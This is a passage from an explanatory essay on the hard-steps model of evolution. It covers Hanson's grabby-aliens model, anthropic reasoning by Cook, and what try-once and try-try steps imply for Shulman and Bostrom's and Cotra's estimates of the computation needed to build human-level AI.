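- **The expansion speed.** Most visible alien regions would look larger than the full moon, and we see none. This is unsurprising if they expand at close to the speed of light, because they would arrive soon after their first light did, and we could not have arisen in a place they had already reached. Speeds below about a third of the speed of light fit badly, and Hanson and colleagues conclude that the speed is over half.

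By these estimates, grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50% of the universe. Each will eventually control 100,000 to 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one 200 million to 2 billion years from now.

The birth rate depends on the assumption that any steps between us and a grabby civilization are try-once steps or short delays. A hard try-try step ahead would raise n by one. It would also put a long wait between a civilization like ours and a grabby one, so our date would no longer be typical.

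Past try-once steps affect the birth rate too. In the model, the chance of a start by time t is (t/k)^n, where k is a timescale. A try-once step multiplies this chance by a constant, which has the same effect as a longer k. With n = 6, a try-once step with a one-in-a-million chance of success makes k ten times longer. Since Hanson and colleagues fit k to today's date, their estimate already includes the effect of any past try-once steps.

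The model also implies a smaller filter. Many expanding civilizations could exist without our seeing them if their light has not reached us yet. One per million galaxies, with an average of 10^8 stars per galaxy, is one per 10^14 stars, which makes the filter 14 factors of ten, compared with 22 in the 1998 essay.

### Why humans look early

Most stars will outlast the Sun, so if the chance of success grows as T^n, most advanced life should appear on long-lived planets in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that over 99% of it would appear after today, unless n is below 3 and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

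Hanson and colleagues explain this with a deadline. Grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, so any civilization that sees an empty sky has to appear before then. The usual alternative explanation is that planets around small, long-lived stars are uninhabitable, because of flares or because one side always faces the star. Hanson and colleagues object that this explanation has to rule out nearly all such planets, not just make them less suitable. It also assumes that advanced life can only arise by a path close to Earth's, when many planets are ocean worlds on which most of these problems would hardly matter.

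The next table shows how the puzzle depends on step type. It applies their timing formula to planets that last up to 100 billion years, using a middle value for how quickly the formation of habitable stars declines. The first row assumes that every unlikely step is try-once and that delays take 4.6 billion years, the age of the Earth.

| Hard try-try steps | Advanced life that would have appeared by today |
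|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 0.05% |
| 6 | 0.00006% |

Adding try-once steps to any row of the table leaves the percentage unchanged. Replacing try-try steps with try-once steps moves us up the table and weakens the puzzle, but if only three of six were replaced, humans would still be among the earliest 0.05%. The puzzle largely disappears only if nearly all the unlikely steps were try-once. If planets last up to 20,000 billion years, even one try-try step puts us among the first 0.03%, while the figure stays at 20% if there are none.

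One of the paper's results is that fewer than about 10% of stars whose planets had produced advanced life by today would be as young as the Sun, unless n is about 4 or less or no planet lasts much beyond 20 billion years. Hanson and colleagues say this supports either a low n or the idea that life began around an older star and spread here.

Only months earlier, in a December 2020 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson had proposed try-once steps to explain a closely related puzzle, why we live on a small planet around a fairly short-lived star. He also raised the possibility that life near long-lived stars arrives too late because earlier life has already spread, which is the idea behind the deadline.

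The deadline accounts for our early date and short-lived star, but not for our planet's size, since a larger planet would still have an advantage that grows with n. Try-once steps reduce all three problems. Hanson added to the post in January that each giant elliptical galaxy has 100 to 10,000 times as many habitable Earth-like planets as the Milky Way. Neither explanation helps with this, because extra planets improve the odds with either kind of step.

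### Quiet civilizations and humanity's chances

If there are R quiet civilizations for each grabby one, the chance that a quiet civilization gives rise to a grabby one is 1/R, which is the combined probability of the try-once steps still ahead. In *SETI Optimism is Human Future Pessimism*, a March 2021 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson points out that a large R makes finding alien signals more likely but a long human future less likely.

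If n = 6 and quiet civilizations last a million years, then R, the ratio of quiet to loud civilizations, has to exceed 1,000 before we should expect even one quiet civilization to have been active where its light could be reaching us now. R has to exceed 10,000 before we should expect one other civilization ever to have existed in our galaxy, and ten million before we should expect one to be active there now. When Hanson asked for this ratio in a Twitter poll, the median answer was about 2,500. In another poll he asked for humanity's chance of producing a loud civilization, and the answers imply an R of about 2.5.

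A reader of Moore's review objected that the model attributes to aliens a human, almost Victorian, urge to expand. Another replied that the model needs only a few civilizations to expand, since those will dominate the universe whatever the others do. This explains why some grabby civilizations might exist, but it doesn't justify treating our date as typical of them, because the few that expand might arise in different conditions and at different times from us.

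### What our own existence is evidence for

Tristan Cook extended the model in 2022 and showed how much its conclusions depend on how observers reason from their own existence. In Cook's version, a factor w includes the product of the probabilities of all past try-once steps. Halving w halves the number of civilizations that would arise if none blocked any others, but doesn't change when they would arise. A separate factor gives the fraction of civilizations that become grabby, so past and future try-once steps can have different effects.

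Cook compared two rules. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you were a random member of all the observers who actually exist in some class, such as everyone in a civilization at our stage. Under the *self-indication assumption*, you reason as if you were drawn from all the observers who might have existed, so you give more credence to theories with more observers like you.

Suppose one theory predicts ten civilizations, one of which resembles ours, and another predicts 1,000, ten of which resemble ours. Self-sampling favours the first theory by ten to one, because a tenth of its civilizations resemble ours, compared with a hundredth in the second. Self-indication favours the second by ten to one, because it predicts ten times as many civilizations like ours.

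Under self-sampling, Cook is about 85% confident that there are no grabby civilizations in our future light cone, the region that light leaving us now could ever reach. Under self-indication, Cook is almost certain that there are many. The first result contradicts Hanson and colleagues, who implicitly rely on self-sampling. Cook argues that they use two different classes of observer. They compare us with observers on planets that last about as long as ours when they estimate n from the time the Earth has left, but with all civilizations when they try to show that we are early. If only the first class is used, we are not especially early. If only the second is used, the evidence favours a low n or short-lived planets.

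In *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, a July 2022 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that this restates the paper's own point that without a deadline, one must accept a low n or short planet lifetimes. He also objected that Cook's starting assumptions favoured both. Cook's three priors for n had medians of 0, 1 and 3, and his median limit on planet lifetimes was about 10 billion years, while Hanson puts the actual median lifetime at 5,000 billion. With a much wider prior on lifetimes, the probability of less than one grabby civilization per observable universe fell to about 60%.

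Cook conceded that the prior on n had been naive but maintained that the deadline only partly explains why we are early. If the universe became habitable 5 billion years after the Big Bang, and the deadline falls within the next billion years, some long-lived planets will have had twice as long as Earth to produce a civilization. With n = 6, each would be 64 times as likely as Earth to do so. Both Cook's objection and the earliness puzzle are much weaker if n is low. With try-once steps, n could be low and civilizations still rare, in which case we may be alone.

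Self-indication favours theories in which many civilizations reach our stage, so it counts against a large past filter, whether of try-once or try-try steps. If the sky is nevertheless empty, most of those civilizations must fail at try-once steps still ahead of us. Cook's model can't show how strong this effect is, because it assumes that at least 1% of civilizations become grabby.

*The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* disputes this consequence. If grabby civilizations run many simulations of early civilizations, most observers like us are in those simulations, and self-indication then favours theories in which many civilizations expand. *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News* questions whether a late filter would be worse, because a universe with a late filter contains somewhat more life than one with an early filter.

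## What step type implies for how hard intelligence is to produce

If the evolution of intelligence included very unlikely steps, engineers who try to build it might face the same difficulty. The roboticist Hans Moravec drew the opposite lesson from evolution in 1976. He argued that evolved minds should make us confident that we can build artificial ones, just as birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible. The philosopher David Chalmers put the argument more formally in 2010, reasoning that because blind evolution produced human intelligence, human engineers can probably produce it too, and before long.

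Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that this argument also needs the premise that evolution would produce human-level intelligence on most planets with life. Because of the observation selection effect, we can't rule out from our existence alone that it does so on only one such planet in 10^1000.

In the slides for his talk *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Carl Shulman notes that observers could easily have evolved on a planet without sonar, so finding sonar on Earth is evidence that it is fairly easy to evolve. Finding intelligence on Earth is not the same kind of evidence, because observers could not have evolved without it.

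The self-indication assumption, which favours theories with more observers like us, would almost by itself settle how hard intelligence is to produce. In the example above, it favours easy intelligence by a factor of about 10^1000. Shulman and Bostrom warn that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no data. Anyone who objects needs evidence from Earth's history, and what that evidence implies depends heavily on the kind of step.

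### The evolution anchor

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, used evolution to estimate how much computation might be needed to build human-level AI. This *evolution anchor* was the most conservative of several estimates in a report on "biological anchors". It adds up the computation that nervous systems have done since they first evolved:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 operations per second = 10^41 operations

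The third figure is low because most animals are tiny, with nervous systems like those of small worms.

By comparison, Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27 operations. That is among the largest training runs of 2026, but the anchor is about 14 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) higher. Training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to the research institute Epoch AI. If that growth could continue, they would reach 10^41 operations in about 20 years.

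*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* collects critics' proposed changes in both directions. Simulating the whole Earth down to its molecules would raise the figure to 10^60. Ege Erdil suggested an upper bound of 10^45, based on the energy available for computation on Earth. Selection effects could raise the figure by up to six orders of magnitude, giving a range of 10^41 to 10^47. Marius Hobbhahn, on the other hand, argued that evolution searches so inefficiently that the anchor deserves a weight of only 3% in a forecast.

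Shulman and Bostrom had earlier argued that evolution was an inefficient way to produce intelligence, because much of natural selection acted on other things, such as contests between immune systems and parasites. They thought an engineer who avoided this waste could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, but they had no good way to choose between those figures. The anchor is therefore a very loose upper bound, and progress in AI now gives more direct evidence of how much computation is needed. But if evolution on Earth was extraordinarily lucky, rerunning it with 10^41 operations might usually fail to produce intelligence, in which case the anchor would not be an upper bound on the computation a rerun requires.

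### Did apes become human too fast for a hard step?

One defence against this worry is based on timing. In the hard-steps model, hard try-try steps on successful planets take equally long on average, which for the Earth means hundreds of millions of years. The human and chimpanzee lineages split about 6 million years ago. If the difficult part of intelligence evolved after the split, it seems to have evolved much too fast to be a hard try-try step.

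The chance that a given gap takes up less than a fraction x of the window, with n hard steps and no delays, is

1 − (1 − x)^n

Six million years is about 0.11% of a 5.4-billion-year window. With n = 5, the chance of so short a gap is about 0.6%.

This figure applies only if the step could not have occurred before the split. If earlier apes, or large-brained animals generally, could have made the same innovation, then the step may have been possible for hundreds of millions of years, even though it happened only within the last 6 million. We should also expect the last hard step to be recent if it led directly to observers, because they would be looking back soon after it.

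The timing is much better evidence against *two* hard try-try steps since the split, because the gap between them would have to fit into 6 million years. Shulman and Bostrom therefore conclude with high confidence that there was at most one. Shulman suggests that there was probably no more than one since the first primates, 55 to 85 million years ago. By the same formula, the chance of a gap that short is 5 to 8%, so this limit is less certain.

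The speed of an evolutionary step is no evidence against its being a try-once step. Shulman and Bostrom concede this in a footnote, using nervous systems as an example. Nervous systems might evolve quickly on most planets with life, but few of the possible designs might be able to grow into a human-like brain. The first design to evolve would fill the available niches and keep the others out.

A try-once step between apes and humans is harder to imagine. A less capable tool-using species might have spread over the whole planet and kept any better one from evolving. But the step would be try-once only if that species, or others like it, survived until the planet became uninhabitable. If it died out after a few million years, other animals could try again. A nervous system shared by almost all animals would be much harder to replace, so a try-once step is more plausible in the evolution of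 nervous systems than in the last 6 million years.

### Slow searches with quick endings

A hard try-try step could also be hidden in a record of rapid evolution. *Computation complexity of AGI design*, a discussion forum post, proposes that human intelligence has a hard part and an easy part. In this proposal, the hard part appeared by extraordinary luck in a chimp-like ancestor, replacing a crude substitute that worked only in a narrow range of situations. Natural selection then quickly improved the easy part, which produced the rapid change from apes to humans.

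The post notes that this proposal implies a suspicious coincidence if some supporting trait evolved just before the hard part. Its best candidate for such a trait is hands, which it dates to about 100 million years ago. In a history with five hard steps, a gap that short has about a 9% chance, so the objection is not very strong.

One reader pointed out that chimpanzees already show self-awareness, problem solving and some understanding of other minds, which suggests that any hard step came earlier. Others questioned why there should be a hard part at all. The post compares designing intelligence to a class of mathematical problems whose difficulty seems to grow explosively with their size, but such problems can be easy at the sizes that matter in practice. The post also concludes that engineers would have to copy the hard part from the human brain. They have since built very capable AI systems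 without doing so, which counts against that conclusion.

Hanson's try-menu-combo step, which requires several separately evolving parts to be available together, is another way a long search can end abruptly. Hands, vocal control, social learning and large brains might each have had a long history before one lineage combined them, and only the combining would have been quick. If so, the difficulty of evolving intelligence may be little guide to the difficulty of building AI, since a computer program can do without several of these parts.

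### Intelligence in other animals

Other intelligent animals are better evidence than dates because they can count against both try-once and try-try steps. Observers need intelligence to have evolved only in their own ancestors, so if it also evolved in other lineages on their planet, selection effects don't explain why.

Octopuses are the most distant from humans. Our last common ancestor, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Yet octopuses have large central nervous systems and good memories, communicate visually, and use tools. Crows and ravens, whose lineage separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves. Shulman and Bostrom describe a crow named Betty that, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull up a bucket of food. Elephants, whose lineage separated from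 ours about 100 million years ago, seem comparable to great apes in several ways.

If evolving this level of intelligence from a simple worm had required a step with a one-in-a-billion chance, and each lineage had to complete that step separately, we should not expect several lineages to have succeeded. This holds for both try-try and try-once steps.

The proviso matters because all these animals inherited nerve cells from a common ancestor, and Shulman and Bostrom treat nervous systems as having evolved only once. That ancestor may also have had some less obvious advantage. Eyes, for example, evolved separately in many lineages, but all of them use proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, which the common ancestor already had. A lucky try-once step before that ancestor would have benefited octopuses, crows and humans equally, so we can't infer from their shared success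 how lucky the step was.

These animals also don't show that the last part of the path was easy. An octopus brain may work in a way that can't be extended to human-level thought, much as a chess program can beat any human at chess without being a useful start on other problems. No other species has reached our level, but this is weaker evidence of difficulty than it looks, because the first species to do so may prevent the rest from following. Humans have already driven many species to extinction.

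Shulman therefore leaves open that human-level intelligence evolves easily from worm-like ancestors, that there is a hard step between animals like crows and humans, or that our distant ancestors' nerve cells were unusually easy to extend. Try-once steps make the last possibility the most troublesome, because neither dates nor other animals provide evidence about it.

One reader of a summary of the 2012 paper pointed to some rather old charts in which brain size relative to body size shows little or no growth while dinosaurs dominated the land, then an increase soon after the asteroid impact 66 million years ago. Perhaps life had settled into a state that did not favour intelligence, and escaping it required an impact large enough to wipe out the dinosaurs but small enough to spare some mammals and birds. If so, crows and elephants would owe their intelligence to the same lucky event as humans.

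They would still show that large brains evolved more than once after the impact, but not that planets usually escape the trap. Octopuses fit the proposal less well, because it isn't obvious why an impact would have changed life in the sea in the same way. The trap also might not be permanent. If large impacts are frequent, escaping it would be a try-try step, and possibly an easy one.

### How much to correct the anchor

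If evolution on Earth was lucky, the evolution anchor needs to be corrected upward. Erdil noticed that multiplying it by the number of planets that would have to try before one succeeded is too pessimistic for try-try steps, because running evolution for longer on one planet is more effective than running it on more planets.

Erdil started from the grabby-aliens model. If the origins of expanding civilizations are about a billion light years apart, there is roughly one for every 10^20 planets, so the chance of success on any one planet is about 10^−20. With n hard try-try steps, the chance grows as T^n. To raise it by 20 orders of magnitude, the time must therefore grow by about

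20/n orders of magnitude

With n = 10, a hundred times as long is enough. With n = 5, it takes 10,000 times as long, which raises the anchor from 10^41 to 10^45. With n = 1, the correction is the full 20 orders of magnitude. A try-menu-combo step, which adds more than one to n, would make the correction smaller.

This correction is close to the smallest possible because it assumes the steps are about equally hard. The T^n rule fails once the available time is longer than the expected time of any of the steps. If four of the five steps each have an expected time of ten windows, the fifth must have an expected time of about 8 × 10^13 windows for the total chance to be 10^−20. The correction is then nearly 14 orders of magnitude instead of 4. Hanson considered a lumpy filter good news for humanity's future, but it makes intelligence harder to produce if engineers have to repeat the hardest step.

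Erdil's calculation covers only try-try steps. We can extend it to try-once steps, although this extension is not Erdil's. More time doesn't help with a try-once step, so the only remedy is to start again. If try-once steps supply s of the 20 orders, the correction becomes

s + (20 − s)/n

The table uses five equally hard try-try steps, except in the last row, which has none.

| Orders from try-once steps | Orders from try-try steps | Correction (orders) | Corrected anchor |
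|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 4 | 10^45 |
| 5 | 15 | 5 + 3 = 8 | 10^49 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 + 2 = 12 | 10^53 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 10^61 |

In the third row, evolution needs about 10^10 full reruns, each lasting 100 times as long as the Earth's window. The dates in Earth's history fit the first three rows equally well. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* allows for a correction of six orders of magnitude in its upper figure of 10^47. With n = 5, the correction is larger than that if try-once steps account for more than 2.5 of the 20 orders of magnitude.

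### What engineers don't have to repeat

These corrections assume that engineers must repeat every unlikely step. But engineers already have computers, so they don't need to find a genetic code, evolve complex cells or invent sex. Shulman notes that early hard steps therefore seem less relevant to designing AI. If nearly all of the 20 orders of magnitude came from steps before the first nerve cells, the evolution anchor needs almost no correction, even if those steps were all try-once.

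A single try-try step after nerve cells could still make intelligence hard to produce. If the five try-try steps were equally hard and only one came after nerve cells, repeating that one would take thousands of times as long as the Earth's window. Repeating all five would take only five times longer than that, because their expected times add rather than multiply. Early luck would also matter if it gave nerve cells a design that engineers would have to rediscover.

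Engineers have a further advantage with try-once steps because they can save their work. A programmer who has locked in a bad design can go back to the version just before that choice and try a different design. Shulman and Bostrom note that dead ends could trap engineers too, but that people are better than evolution at switching to a new approach.

Repeating only the try-once steps can reduce the correction by several orders of magnitude. In the third row of the table, suppose the ten orders from try-once steps come from a single step, whose outcome is settled within a millionth of the window. Repeating only that step 10^10 times takes 10^4 windows, while full reruns would take 10^12, so the correction falls from 12 orders to about 4. If two such steps supply five orders each, an engineer who saves the result once the first succeeds needs about 200,000 short attempts in all. These take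 a fifth of a window, and the correction falls to the 2 orders from the try-try steps.

To save this much, the engineer has to recognize a failure soon after it happens. For example, a nervous system that could never evolve into a human-like brain might still work well for a worm. If its defect shows only when much larger brains evolve, each attempt has to run until then, and most of the saving disappears.
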